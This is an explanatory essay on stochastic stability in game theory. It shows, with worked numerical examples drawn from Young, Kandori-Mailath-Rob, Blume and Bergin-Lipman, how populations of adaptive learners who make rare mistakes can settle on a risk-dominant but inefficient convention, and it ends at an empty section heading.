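# Stochastic stability and the selection of inefficient conventions by adaptive learners

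## How can a whole population be stuck with a convention that is worse for everyone?

A convention is a way of acting that nearly everyone in a population follows and that each member prefers to follow as long as the others do. Examples include driving on the right, the meanings of words, the forms of money and the width of railway track. Young (1996) wrote in *The Economics of Convention* that it is hardly an exaggeration to say that convention governs almost every economic and social institution to some extent.

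Many conventions work about as well as their alternatives, such as driving on the left or the right, but a convention can also last when it is plainly worse than an available alternative. Families in China bound their daughters' feet for many centuries, and then nearly all of them stopped within a single generation. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, points out that foot binding improved a girl's marriage prospects. A family that gave up the practice alone would have hurt its daughter's prospects, so even parents who hated it had a reason to continue.

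Stochastic stability is the part of game theory that deals with which convention a population ends up with in the long run, when its members learn from each other's behaviour and occasionally make mistakes. Economists worked out the main models in the early 1990s. In the best-known ones, the population often ends up with the safer convention even where another would leave every member better off. But a population can get stuck even before anyone makes a mistake, as a simple game with two actions and four payoffs shows.

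### A game with two resting points

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game, in this sense, is a list of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each gets from every combination of actions. Take as a running example two agents who meet and choose A or B, neither knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs to one of them are these, and the other agent faces the same table:

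| | The other plays A | The other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **You play A** | 4 | 0 |
| **You play B** | 3 | 2 |

An agent's best response is the action with the highest payoff given what the other agent does. Against an A-player, A yields 4 and B yields 3, so the best response is A. Against a B-player, B yields 2 and A yields 0, so the best response is B. This is a coordination game because each agent does best by matching the other.

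A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. This game has two equilibria in which the players don't randomise, one where both play A and one where both play B. Both are strict, meaning that a player who switches alone does worse, losing 1 if both were playing A and 2 if both were playing B.

If a thousand agents meet repeatedly in random pairs and all of them play B, each earns 2 per meeting. They would all prefer that everyone played A, because each would then earn 4. But an agent who switches to A alone will meet only B-players and earn 0 every time. The agents all understand the payoffs and choose freely, but a great many of them would have to switch together, and each controls only one choice. Economists would call all-B an inefficient convention, because everyone is worse off under it than under another convention they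 could have had.

This game differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the more famous story about people who fail to get what they all want. If the 4 in the table were lowered to 2.5, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Two A-players would still do better than two B-players, but B would give a higher payoff whatever the other player did, so all-A would not last once agents followed their own interest. With the 4 in place, all-A needs no enforcement. The only difficulty is reaching it, because a population that got there would stay for the same reason that it now stays at all-B.

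### Lewis's definition, and a looser one

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in his book *Convention* (1969), and his account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026). Lewis started from problems like choosing a side of the road, where matching has a payoff of 1, failing to match has a payoff of 0, and neither solution is better than the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis defines a regularity in behaviour as a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and everyone prefers general conformity provided that at least all but one conform. There must also be an alternative regularity that people would have preferred to follow on the same condition.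 All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

All-B in the running example doesn't quite meet Lewis's definition of a convention, which requires people to prefer that others conform. A B-player earns 2 from a partner who conforms and 3 from one who plays A by mistake, so she prefers that others deviate. All-A fails too, because Lewis also required a convention to have an alternative of the same kind, and all-B doesn't qualify. The philosopher Seumas Miller made this objection using the stag hunt, a closely related game that comes from Rousseau. Hunters can go after a stag, which feeds everyone well but only if all take part, or each can catch hares alone. Miller argued that hunting hares isn't a possible convention on Lewis's terms, while hunting stag intuitively is one, so Lewis was wrong to demand a conventional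 alternative.

Economists mostly use a looser definition. Young's 1996 article defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing", and both all-A and all-B fit this. The looser definition is the right one for explaining how populations get stuck, because a B-player stays with B because she would lose by switching alone, whether or not she would be glad to see someone else switch.

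### The better convention and the safer one

Many game theorists have thought that sensible players would choose A, but van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, questioned the usual argument for this. The argument is that players know they would talk each other into the better outcome if they could talk, so they can choose it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson found this close to assuming collective rationality outright, and they offered a bet as a counterexample. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both gain if both accept, but plenty of people would still hesitate, and van Damme and Carlsson suspected that many would do so even after talking with the stranger.

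Refinements of Nash equilibrium don't distinguish between the two conventions either. Game theorists have proposed many of these extra tests of rationality or robustness to rule out implausible equilibria, but both conventions are strict equilibria, which pass all the established tests.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten took up the problem in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) and separated two ways in which one equilibrium can beat another. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than the other one does. In the running example that is all-A, by 4 to 2. Risk dominance concerns a player who has no idea what the other will do. Suppose she treats A and B as equally likely. Then playing A earns her

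½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2,

and playing B earns her

½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5.

B is the better choice under that kind of ignorance, so all-B is risk-dominant. There is a second route to the same verdict, which van Damme and Carlsson use: multiply together what each player would lose by leaving the equilibrium alone, and pick the equilibrium with the larger product. For all-A the product is 1 × 1 = 1, for all-B it is 2 × 2 = 4. (In games with two players the rival versions of the idea that van Damme and Carlsson compared all agree. With three or more players they generally come apart.)

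The two criteria can conflict with other numbers too. In the simplest stag hunt, hunting hares yields a fixed payoff *x* between 0 and 1, while hunting the stag yields 1 if the other hunter joins in and 0 if not. Hunting hares is risk-dominant whenever *x* is above one half, although two hunters who both choose the stag always do better. Van Damme and Carlsson list situations with this structure: living off one's own produce or taking it to a market that may be empty, and shirking or putting in effort that is wasted unless enough colleagues do the same.

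Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first when the two criteria conflict, though they knew that the justification was questionable. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, dropped that priority and based his theory on the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy. Since one of the subject's two founders changed his mind, it seems fair to say that pure reasoning about what rational players would do hadn't settled the matter. In the theory of learning populations, agents adjust to what they see others doing instead of reasoning their way to an equilibrium, and the question is where that adjustment leads.

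### The switching threshold

Let *x* be the share of the population that currently plays A, and write the payoffs in general form: an A-player gets *a* from meeting another A-player and *b* from meeting a B-player, while a B-player gets *c* from an A-player and *d* from another B-player. For a coordination game *a* must be larger than *c*, and *d* larger than *b*. If agents meet at random in a large population, the average payoffs are

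A earns *ax* + *b*(1 − *x*),

B earns *cx* + *d*(1 − *x*).

A is the best response when the first line is larger than the second. Collecting terms, that happens when

(*a* − *c*)*x* > (*d* − *b*)(1 − *x*).

The left side is what A gains over B against A-players, weighted by how common they are, and the right side is what A loses against B-players, weighted in the same way. Solving for *x* gives the switching threshold, the share of the population that must play A before A becomes the best response:

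*x*\* = (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

In the running example, *a* − *c* is 1 and *d* − *b* is 2, so the threshold is 2/3, and a simple majority playing A, the better action, isn't enough to sustain it. When 60 percent of agents play A, an A-player earns 2.4 on average and a B-player earns 2.6, so agents who revise their choice switch to B. At 70 percent, A earns 2.8 and B earns 2.7, so they switch to A. At exactly two thirds, both actions earn about 2.67 and nobody has a reason to switch. This is also an equilibrium, but it isn't a useful prediction, because the slightest change in either direction leads the whole population to settle on the same action.

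A convention's basin of attraction is the set of population states from which learning without mistakes leads to that convention. The basin of all-B contains every state in which the share playing A is below the two-thirds threshold, and the basin of all-A contains the rest, so the worse convention has a basin twice as large as the better one.

The risk-dominant convention is the one with the larger basin. Sandholm (1998) gives a short argument for this in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*. A player who thinks A and B equally likely is in the same position as a member of a population split half and half, so the risk-dominant action is the best response at *x* = ½. The basin of the risk-dominant convention therefore contains the halfway point, which makes it the larger basin. All-B is risk-dominant exactly when *d* − *b* is larger than *a* − *c*, or equivalently,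 when the threshold is above one half.

The formula, however, depends only on the losses from deviating. It does not directly compare *a* and *d*, the payoffs people get under the two conventions. In a game Sandholm uses, with payoffs 5, 0, 4 and 2, the better convention is worth 5 instead of 4, but its threshold is still two thirds. The threshold is also two thirds with payoffs 104, 0, 103 and 2, where all-A is worth 52 times as much as all-B. Raising the payoff of the better convention does not lower its threshold if those who play B against an A-player gain equally.

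The safe convention can also be the efficient one. Suppose that matching on A gives each agent 2, matching on B gives each 1, and failing to match gives 0. Then *a* − *c* is 2, *d* − *b* is 1, and the threshold drops to one third. Against an opponent equally likely to play either action, A has an expected payoff of 1 and B has one half, so all-A is now both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The two criteria favor different conventions only when the better action also exposes an agent to a large enough loss from a partner who doesn't go along. Even in this game, a population that starts with fewer than a third of its members playing A will move to all-B, the inefficient convention, and stay there.

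### A population as a Markov chain

If learners never made mistakes, the starting point would determine the outcome, but real learners sometimes make them. In the models Young describes, agents know only their own experience and a sample of other people's. They usually choose the best response to what they have seen, but occasionally do something else out of inattention, curiosity or some odd belief. Any such departure from the learning rule is called a mistake, including the choices of a newcomer who doesn't know the local custom. The probability of a mistake is the error rate, ε.

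Because agents sometimes make mistakes, the population's future is random. We can model it as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. For a thousand agents who respond to the current mix of actions, the state is the number who play A, from 0 to 1,000. If 640 agents play A now, how the population reached that number doesn't affect what happens next. If the agents also remember the last few rounds, those rounds become part of the state and the same mathematics applies.

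If agents can always make mistakes, no convention is permanent. Even when everyone plays B, there is a tiny chance that enough agents play A at the same moment to carry the population over the threshold, so the population keeps moving between conventions. Over a long enough time, the share of periods spent in each state approaches a fixed number that does not depend on where the population began. These shares are the long-run distribution of the chain. Sandholm compares this to tossing a coin, where the proportion of heads is predictable over many tosses even though no single toss is. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not approach zero as the error rate does.

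Sandholm's stripped-down version makes the arithmetic easy. In each period every agent switches action with probability ε, independently of the others, and then all of them move to the best response to whatever mix has resulted. Every period thus ends at all-A or all-B, and only two numbers matter: *p*, the chance per period of tipping from all-A to all-B, and *q*, the chance of tipping back. Since the population can't leave all-A twice without returning in between, departures and returns must balance in the long run. If *m* is the share of time at all-A, then *mp* = (1 − *m*)*q*, and so

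*m* = *q* / (*p* + *q*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the population has a 1 in 100 chance (*p*) of tipping out of all-A in any period and a 1 in 400 chance (*q*) of tipping out of all-B. On average, a stay at all-A lasts 100 periods and a stay at all-B lasts 400, so the population spends a fifth of its time at all-A, the better convention. If both kinds of tipping become a million times rarer, that long-run share stays the same, but the average stay grows to 100 million periods at all-A and 400 million at all-B.

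Which convention eventually prevails depends on the ratio of *p* to *q*, while how long a population stays where it is depends on their size. We can therefore know which convention will prevail without knowing how long the switch will take. The field's central theorem concerns the ratio. It states that when mistakes are rare and equally likely in every direction, a large population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant convention. Sandholm accepted the theorem but doubted its use as a forecast, because even in a population of moderate size the first switch can take so long that we should expect people to keep the convention they started with. In the friendly game, where matching on A gives a payoff of 2 and matching on B gives a payoff of 1, a large population that starts at all-B may well keep following that convention for longer than any period we would want to forecast, even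 though it is worse for everyone and has almost no share of the long-run distribution.

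## How do rare mistakes decide which convention prevails?

When mistakes are rare and all equally likely, a population spends nearly all its time at the convention that takes the most mistakes to upset. With two conventions, we can find it by comparing how many mistakes it takes to upset each one. With three or more, the routes from one convention to another also matter.

Biologists already had a test for whether a population would keep using a strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when everyone uses it, a small group that switches to another does worse than the rest. Both conventions in the running example are stable in this sense. If 5 percent of an all-B population switches to A, the A-players earn 0.2 on average and the B-players earn 2.05. If 5 percent of an all-A population switches to B, the B-players earn 2.95 and the A-players earn 3.8. In both cases the population returns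 to its original convention.

This test considers only one small disturbance. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, argued that it therefore doesn't capture long-run stability in a system that random shocks keep hitting. Such shocks upset some conventions more easily than others, and they introduced stochastic stability to describe this difference. They showed that stochastic stability differs both from evolutionary stability and from being an attractor, a state to which a system returns after any small enough push.

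Foster and Young added the randomness to the population as a whole. According to Blume's *Population Games* (1995), the models that followed in 1993 added it to individual decisions instead. Blume also distinguishes these mistakes from the "trembles" that game theorists had long used to test equilibria. Trembles are errors that players only imagine might happen, while the mistakes in a learning population actually occur and change how the population behaves.

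### Ten students and two computer systems

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, explained their model with a story about ten students in a dormitory who each use one of two computer systems. The students meet at random and can work together only if their computers are compatible. When two students meet, each gets 2 if both use the better system, 1 if both use the worse one, and nothing if their systems differ.

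The model combines inertia, myopia and mistakes. Inertia arises because computers are expensive, so not every student reconsiders in every period. Those who do are myopic, meaning that they choose the best response to the present mix of computers without forecasting how it will change. Mistakes occur when a student occasionally moves out and the replacement arrives with whichever computer they already own.

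The better system is the best response as soon as more than a third of the students use it. If everyone has the worse system, four newcomers with the better one are enough to make the others switch, because four out of ten is more than a third. Switching the other way takes seven newcomers with the worse system, because the better system's share must fall below a third. The students therefore move to the better system more easily than they leave it, and in the long run they nearly always use it.

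In a ten-agent version of the running example, each agent responds to the share of the whole population playing A, herself included. A becomes the best response when more than two thirds play it, so a population at all-B needs seven simultaneous mistakes to reach all-A. A population at all-A needs only four to reach all-B, since the six remaining A-players are less than two thirds of the population. The dormitory example has the same mistake counts, but here the inefficient convention is the one that takes fewer mistakes to reach.

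### Why three extra mistakes matter so much

An advantage of seven mistakes to four is decisive because each additional mistake needed for an escape multiplies the probability of that escape by roughly ε.

Take Sandholm's simple timing again, in which each agent may switch by mistake and then everyone moves to the best response, so that every period ends at all-A or all-B. There are 210 ways to choose four agents out of ten and 120 ways to choose seven. When ε is small, the chance per period of leaving all-A is therefore about 210ε⁴, and the chance of leaving all-B is about 120ε⁷. Since departures and returns balance in the long run, the share of time at all-A is

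120ε⁷ / (210ε⁴ + 120ε⁷) ≈ (4/7)ε³.

This goes to zero with ε, so the share of time at all-B goes to one. The exact binomial probabilities give the following figures:

| Error rate ε | Chance per period of leaving all-A | Chance per period of leaving all-B | Long-run share of time at all-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 140 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 78 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 970 | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 12,500 |
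| 0.01 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 860 billion | 1 in 1.7 million |

When agents make fewer mistakes, both conventions become harder to leave, but the effect is much stronger for all-B. Halving the error rate from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the share of time spent at the better convention by a factor of about nine.

You might suspect that the result depends on mistakes happening all at once. It doesn't. Blume works with agents who revise one at a time, so the number of A-players never changes by more than one, and in the running example his method yields an exact answer. In the long run the population must move from *n* A-players to *n* + 1 as often as it moves back. Apply this to each of the ten steps between all-B and all-A and multiply the results together. On the way up, the first seven steps each need a mistake and the last three are best responses. On the way down, the first four steps need a mistake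 and the other six don't. The factors for how many agents are available to switch cancel out. If ε is the chance that an agent who revises picks the wrong action, the odds of finding the population at all-A as against all-B are

ε⁷(1 − ε)³ / ε⁴(1 − ε)⁶ = (ε / (1 − ε))³.

With an error rate of 0.1 that is 1 to 729. The exponent is again seven minus four.

Blume also gives a reduction that works when the population can take more complicated routes. It records the population's state only when it is at one of two chosen states, A or B. The long-run share of A divided by that of B then equals the probability of getting from B to A without first returning to B, divided by the probability of getting from A to B without first returning to A. Two conventions can therefore be compared using these two escape probabilities, however complicated the process is.

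In populations of other sizes, only the number of mistakes needed changes. With a hundred agents in the running example, it takes 67 mistakes to leave all-B and 34 to leave all-A, so the share of time at all-A shrinks like ε³³. In general, the number of mistakes needed to leave a convention is roughly the size of its basin of attraction times the number of agents. The risk-dominant convention has the larger basin, which is why Kandori, Mailath and Rob found that it is the stochastically stable one.

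The result doesn't depend on how fast agents adjust, either. It holds for any rule under which the action with the higher current payoff becomes more common, whether one agent moves at a time or all do. The adjustment speed affects the path to a convention, but not the number of mistakes needed to enter its basin of attraction.

The population has to be large enough for the larger basin to decide which convention prevails, because agents come in whole numbers. Suppose the threshold for playing A is 55 percent, so that all-B is narrowly risk-dominant, and there are only five agents. Three A-players are 60 percent of the population and two are 40 percent, so leaving either convention takes three mistakes and neither has an advantage. With a hundred agents, leaving all-B takes 55 or 56 mistakes and leaving all-A takes 45 or 46, depending on how agents break the tie at exactly 55 percent, so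 all-B prevails because it has the larger basin.

### Learning from a few remembered cases

The students in the dormitory can see what everyone is doing, but people learning a custom usually know only a few cases, some of them old. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) builds its model of "adaptive play" around this limitation and shows that a group can learn to coordinate with only a little rationality and no common knowledge. Doing without common knowledge is notable because Lewis had made common knowledge part of the definition of a convention.

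*The Evolution of Conventions* models learning as a process called adaptive play. In each round, one player for each role in the game is drawn at random from a large population. Each player looks at a random sample of what others did in recent rounds and chooses the best response to that sample. Occasionally a player makes a mistake and picks an action at random. The state of the process is the record of recent rounds. A convention is a state in which the same equilibrium was played in every recorded round, so a player's best response is the same for every possible sample.

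Suppose the record covers the last twenty rounds and each player samples ten of them. In the running example, a player chooses A if at least seven of the ten cases show A. Starting from all-B, seven players in the same role have to choose A by mistake while the record still holds all their choices. Later players in the other role may sample those seven cases, respond with A, and start a new run of precedents. Starting from all-A, four mistaken choices of B are enough. These are the same numbers as before, but the mistakes can now be spread over several rounds because the record preserves them.

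The number of mistakes needed to escape a convention also depends on how many cases each player consults, and no longer on the size of the population. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, noted this for a related model in which agents sample only some of their contemporaries. If a million people each judge by ten cases, seven mistakes can move the society to all-A, provided the right people hear about them.

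If Young's players all see the whole record, they can get stuck failing to coordinate. For example, if two players respond only to the last round, in which the first played A and the second played B, each switches to match the other's last action. They fail to coordinate again, and without mistakes they will keep doing so forever. Partial samples break the cycle because the two players sometimes draw cases that lead them to the same action. Much of the later literature assumes that players sample at most half the record. Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024), in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, proved that any incomplete sampling is enough in coordination games with two players and two actions, and that the amount of sampling doesn't affect which conventions are most likely in the long run.

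### Counting along trees

With three conventions, a population might leave its present convention for either of the others, and the easiest way to reach one of them may be to pass through the other first. Comparing two escapes is therefore no longer enough. Young gave a general four-step method for such cases, drawing on mathematics that Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell had developed for physical systems subject to small random shocks.

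1. Find the recurrent classes of the process without mistakes. A recurrent class is a set of states that the population never leaves once it has entered, and within which it can get from any state to any other. In most coordination games each class is a single convention, though Blume gives a game in which one class is an endless cycle.
2. For every ordered pair of classes, find the least number of mistakes that takes the population from one to the other. This number is the resistance.
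3. For each class, draw its trees. A tree has one arrow leading out of every other class, placed so that following the arrows from anywhere ends at the chosen class, its root. Add up the resistances along the arrows.
4. Compare the cheapest tree for each root. Young calls its cost the stochastic potential of that class. The class with the lowest stochastic potential is stochastically stable, and if several tie for lowest, all of them are.

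Young gives an example about who controls property in a marriage. Men and women each propose one of three arrangements: the woman owns everything, the man owns everything, or they own it jointly. If a couple's proposals match, sole ownership gives the owner 5 and the other spouse 1, while joint ownership gives each spouse 3. If the proposals differ, both get nothing.

To turn this into whole numbers, suppose there are 24 men and 24 women, and that at present women own everything. The men get 1 and would get 5 if men owned everything. A man will propose male ownership once a share *s* of the women proposes it and 5*s* is at least 1 − *s*, that is, once *s* reaches one sixth. Four mistaken women are enough. For the men to propose joint ownership instead, 3*s* must reach 1 − *s*, which takes a quarter of the women, or six. If the couples already own property jointly, each spouse gets 3 and can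 hope for at most 5. Then 5*s* has to reach 3(1 − *s*), which takes three eighths of the other sex, or nine people. The resistances are:

| From | To women as owners | To joint ownership | To men as owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women as owners** | – | 6 | 4 |
| **Joint ownership** | 9 | – | 9 |
| **Men as owners** | 4 | 6 | – |

Each root has three trees, so there are nine in all. For joint ownership, one tree goes directly from each kind of sole ownership to joint ownership and requires 6 + 6 = 12 mistakes. Another goes from women as owners to men as owners and then to joint ownership, which requires 4 + 6 = 10. The tree with men and women swapped also requires 10. For women as owners, the three trees require 9 + 4 = 13, 9 + 4 = 13 and 6 + 9 = 15 mistakes. The totals for men as owners are the same. Joint ownership is stochastically stable because its best tree requires the fewest mistakes.

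Resistances are added along trees because the long-run share of a state in a Markov chain is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted there, with each tree contributing the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. A transition with resistance 4 has a probability of about a constant times ε⁴, and one with resistance 6 about a constant times ε⁶, so a tree containing both contributes about a constant times ε¹⁰. As ε shrinks, the tree with the smallest exponent dominates the sum. Each form of sole ownership therefore has a long-run share of roughly ε³ relative to joint ownership. With two conventions, each root has only one tree, which is a single arrow, so the method gives the same count as before, seven against four.

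Young's interpretation is that a convention with very unequal payoffs is easy to dislodge because it takes few shocks to make the most dissatisfied group try something else. By the same arithmetic, joint ownership stays stochastically stable as long as each joint owner gets more than √5, about 2.24, so it would survive even if managing it reduced the couple's benefit by about a quarter. Oddly, the men give up on female ownership after some women propose male ownership by mistake, so the first move comes from the people who stand to lose. This follows from assuming that all mistakes are equally likely, and it is a good reason to ask whether that is true of real mistakes.

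### What carries over to more than two actions

When each player has two actions, the risk-dominant convention prevails. In larger games, comparing conventions in pairs can give the wrong answer. Young describes a game in which one convention gives the two players 6 and 6, another gives them 4 and 10, and mismatched players get nothing. The second convention risk-dominates the first because the product of its payoffs is 40 rather than 36, and it would be stochastically stable if these were the only two conventions. In the whole game, however, the first has the lowest stochastic potential, because other actions open up routes between conventions that the pairwise comparison leaves out.

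An action can do this even if no sensible agent would ever choose it. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Long-run equilibria, dominated strategies, and local interactions*, explains a construction by Kim and Wong. In the running example, it adds a third action, C, whose payoff is always −60. Against a C-player, A's payoff is −20 and B's is −40. C is worse than A and B whatever the other player does, and the game still has the same two conventions.

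Suppose ten agents all play B until one plays C by mistake. The average payoff is then −2 for A and 1.8 − 4 = −2.2 for B. A is the best response, so everyone switches to it, and a single mistake has moved the population to the better convention. Returning to all-B still takes four mistakes. Adding C, a dominated action, is the only change to the game, and it makes all-A the stochastically stable convention. Kim and Wong showed that adding one suitable dominated action can make any strict equilibrium of a coordination game stochastically stable.

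This seems a serious objection to relying on the count of mistakes. Someone applying the theory would have to list every foolish thing an agent might do and how it would affect everyone else. Weidenholzer found that the objection does not hold in large enough populations when agents interact only with their neighbours. In the model, agents stand in a circle and each plays with the *k* nearest agents on either side. One C-player disturbs only its 2*k* neighbours, and the risk-dominant action can spread back from the undisturbed parts of the circle. The original selection holds, whatever dominated actions one adds, if the population is larger than (*k* + 1)(3*k* + 1). This threshold is 8 agents when *k* is 1, and 96 when *k* is 5. In smaller populations, dominated actions can still reverse the outcome.

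A stronger form of risk dominance does give a reliable result when everyone interacts with everyone. Shin, Rob and Morris (1995) introduced the idea in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* for a different problem, in which players are unsure about each other's beliefs. An action is *p*-dominant if it is the only best response whenever the others play it with probability at least *p*, no matter how the remaining probability is divided. In the running example, B is *p*-dominant for every *p* above one third, and A only for *p* above two thirds.

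The important case is *p* = ½. With two actions, ½-dominance is the same as risk-dominance. With more than two, it is a stronger condition, because the action must be the best response when half the population plays it, whatever the other half does. In *On the Relationship Between Risk-Dominance and Stochastic Stability*, Maruta (1995) proved that if a coordination game has a ½-dominant equilibrium, both Young's process and that of Kandori, Mailath and Rob select it. Adding C to the running example doesn't contradict this, because B is then no longer ½-dominant. If half the population plays B and half plays C, the expected payoff is −10 from A and −19 from B.

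*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) provides a tool that makes the proof short. The radius of a convention is the fewest mistakes needed to leave its basin of attraction. Its coradius is the fewest needed to reach that basin from the most difficult starting convention. If the radius exceeds the coradius, the convention is the only stochastically stable one.

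The proof starts with the tree of least total resistance rooted at some other convention. Removing the arrow out of the convention with the large radius, and adding one from the old root to that convention, makes it the root of a new tree. The removed arrow has a resistance of at least the radius, and the added arrow has a resistance of at most the coradius. Since the radius exceeds the coradius, the new tree has a lower total resistance, so no other convention can have the lowest stochastic potential.

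Weidenholzer points out that in a large population, fewer than half the agents have to switch to establish a ½-dominant convention from anywhere else, while more than half have to switch to upset it, so its radius is larger than its coradius and the theorem applies. The theorem also covers some games with no ½-dominant action. In the marriage example, joint ownership isn't ½-dominant, because a woman facing men who are split evenly between joint ownership and female ownership would expect 1.5 from proposing joint ownership and 2.5 from claiming everything. But joint ownership has a radius of 9 and a coradius of 6, so the theorem shows that it is stochastically stable without our having to draw nine trees.

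Neither condition is necessary for stochastic stability. A game may have no ½-dominant convention, or its stable convention may have a radius smaller than its coradius. One then has to compare the rooted trees to find the stable convention.

### When the efficient convention wins

The students in the dormitory end up with the better computer because a student who fails to match gets a payoff of zero with either system. More generally, if an agent who fails to match gets the same payoff under either action, the switching threshold is below one half exactly when matching on A gives a higher payoff than matching on B. The payoff-dominant convention is then also risk-dominant, and a large population spends nearly all its time in that convention.

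In a symmetric two-player game with any number of actions, where a mismatch pays zero, the convention with the highest payoff prevails. Kandori and Rob obtained this result first, and Young later proved it using trees. Moving from a convention worth *u* to one worth *v* requires a share *u* / (*u* + *v*) of the population to switch by mistake. The easiest exit from any inferior convention therefore leads to the best one and requires at most half the population, while every exit from the best convention requires at least half. The tree that requires the fewest mistakes has an arrow from each inferior convention straight to the best one. With conventions worth 4, 3 and 1, for example, those arrows require 3/7 and 1/5 of the population, while the easiest exit from the best convention requires 4/7.

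When groups want different things, as in the marriage example, a convention is efficient in a weaker sense if no other convention gives every group more. Young proved that when there are two groups and both get zero from any mismatch, a stochastically stable convention is always efficient in this sense. It also comes close to making the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible, where he measures satisfaction as a fraction of the most a group could get under any convention. Both sexes get 60 percent of their maximum under joint ownership, while one sex gets 20 percent under sole ownership.

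The weaker meaning still allows waste. Young gives a game with four conventions, whose payoffs to two groups are (23, 13), (23, 12), (40, 1) and (1, 20). The first convention is as good as the second for one group and better for the other, yet both are stochastically stable. The way out of either that needs the fewest mistakes is for the first group to switch in pursuit of the 40. This takes the same number of mistakes in both cases because the first group gives up 23 each time, and the second group's extra point does not affect that number.

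An efficient convention is less secure when more than two people have to agree. Young stated his theorem for any number of groups, but Maruta and Okada (2007), in *Multiplicity and Sensitivity of Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games*, studied games in which several players choose between two actions and found cases that don't fit it. One such game has four players, each from a different group, who earn something only if all four choose alike. An agent estimates the chance that the other three will agree on an action by taking the share of each group she has seen choosing it and multiplying the three shares together. If everyone she has seen from one group has switched by mistake, she puts the chance of agreeing on the old action at zero. One further mistake in each of the other two groups then makes the new action look better. This route takes the same number of mistakes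 in either direction, whatever the payoffs. Unless one convention is much better than the other, no other route takes fewer, so both conventions are stochastically stable.

In the running example, which convention prevails depends on the payoffs from a mismatch. When an A-player meets a B-player, the A-player gets 0 and the B-player gets 3, which is more than she would get from another B-player. If she got less than 2 from the mismatch, the threshold would fall below one half, and it would take at most five mistakes to move the same ten agents to all-A and at least six to move them away from it.

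## Does the result depend on the kind of mistake agents make?

In the standard models, the risk-dominant convention prevails because it takes more mistakes to upset. That argument holds only if mistakes are about equally likely under both conventions. If agents hardly ever err under the efficient convention, a population might leave it less often than it leaves the risk-dominant one, even though leaving it takes fewer mistakes.

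### Error rates that differ between conventions

The result depends heavily on the kind of mistake. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that if the error rate can vary with the state of the population, suitable error rates can support any long-run outcome that was possible without mistakes, however small those rates are. In the running example, a population that makes no mistakes stays forever at whichever convention it reaches. So for any split of time between the two conventions, such as 30 percent at all-A and 70 percent at all-B, some error rates below one in a million produce a long-run split as close to it as you like.

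To see why, suppose there are two conventions, A and B, and agents err with some tiny probability while B is the best response but never while A is. The population eventually leaves all-B and then stays at all-A forever, so its long-run share of time at all-A is 1. If agents err only while A is the best response, the share is 0. Moving gradually from the first pair of error rates to the second changes the share continuously, so it passes through every value between 0 and 1. Bergin and Lipman used a fixed-point argument to extend this to any number of conventions.

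They illustrate the theorem with a game in which two agents get 8 each if both play the first action and 6 each if both play the second. If they differ, the first action yields 0 and the second 4. The first action is the best response only when more than three fifths of the population play it. In a large population, two fifths of the agents must err to leave the efficient convention, and three fifths must err to leave the inefficient one. The error rate is ε when the second action is the best response, and ε to the power *r* when the first is. With *N* agents, the chance of leaving the efficient convention shrinks like ε to the power 2*rN*/5, and that of leaving the inefficient one like ε to the power 3*N*/5. The efficient convention is therefore harder to leave when *r* is above 3/2, which reverses the standard prediction.

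In the running example it takes a third of the population to leave all-A and two thirds to leave all-B, so *r* has to be above 2. (With only ten agents the counts are four and seven, and 7/4 is enough.)

Bergin and Lipman point out that a constant error rate is hard to defend if mistakes are experiments, as economists often describe them. Agents at the efficient convention already earn the highest payoff in the game, so they have little reason to experiment, while agents at the inefficient one might do so in the hope of reaching something better. People who have followed a custom for a long time may also stop testing the alternatives.

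The opposite pattern is also plausible. An agent loses 1 by deviating from all-A and 2 by deviating from all-B, so a careful agent would take more care at all-B. Ille (2015), in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, ties the error rate to this loss and lets agents consult more past cases when they have more to lose. In the running example, both changes make all-B harder to leave. Whether variable error rates help the better convention therefore depends on whether agents respond to what they earn, which is higher at all-A, or to what they would lose by deviating, which is higher at all-B.

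Bergin and Lipman add that the result changes only if the ratio between the error rates keeps growing as mistakes become rarer. If mistakes at all-A stay a hundred times less likely than at all-B as both rates go to zero, the old result stands. But that limit can be a poor guide to a population whose error rates are fixed. Suppose the ten agents from before have an error rate of 0.01 at all-B and 0.0001 at all-A. With the same simple timing, they leave all-B about once in 860 billion periods and all-A about once in 48 trillion, so they spend 98 percent of their time at the better convention. We could describe these two rates as ε and ε/100, or as ε and ε². As ε goes to zero, the first description leads to all-B and the second to all-A, and we have no basis in the actual population for choosing between them.

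Bergin and Lipman concluded that economists needed a model of why mistakes happen before they could expect the approach to yield a prediction.

### Costlier mistakes are rarer

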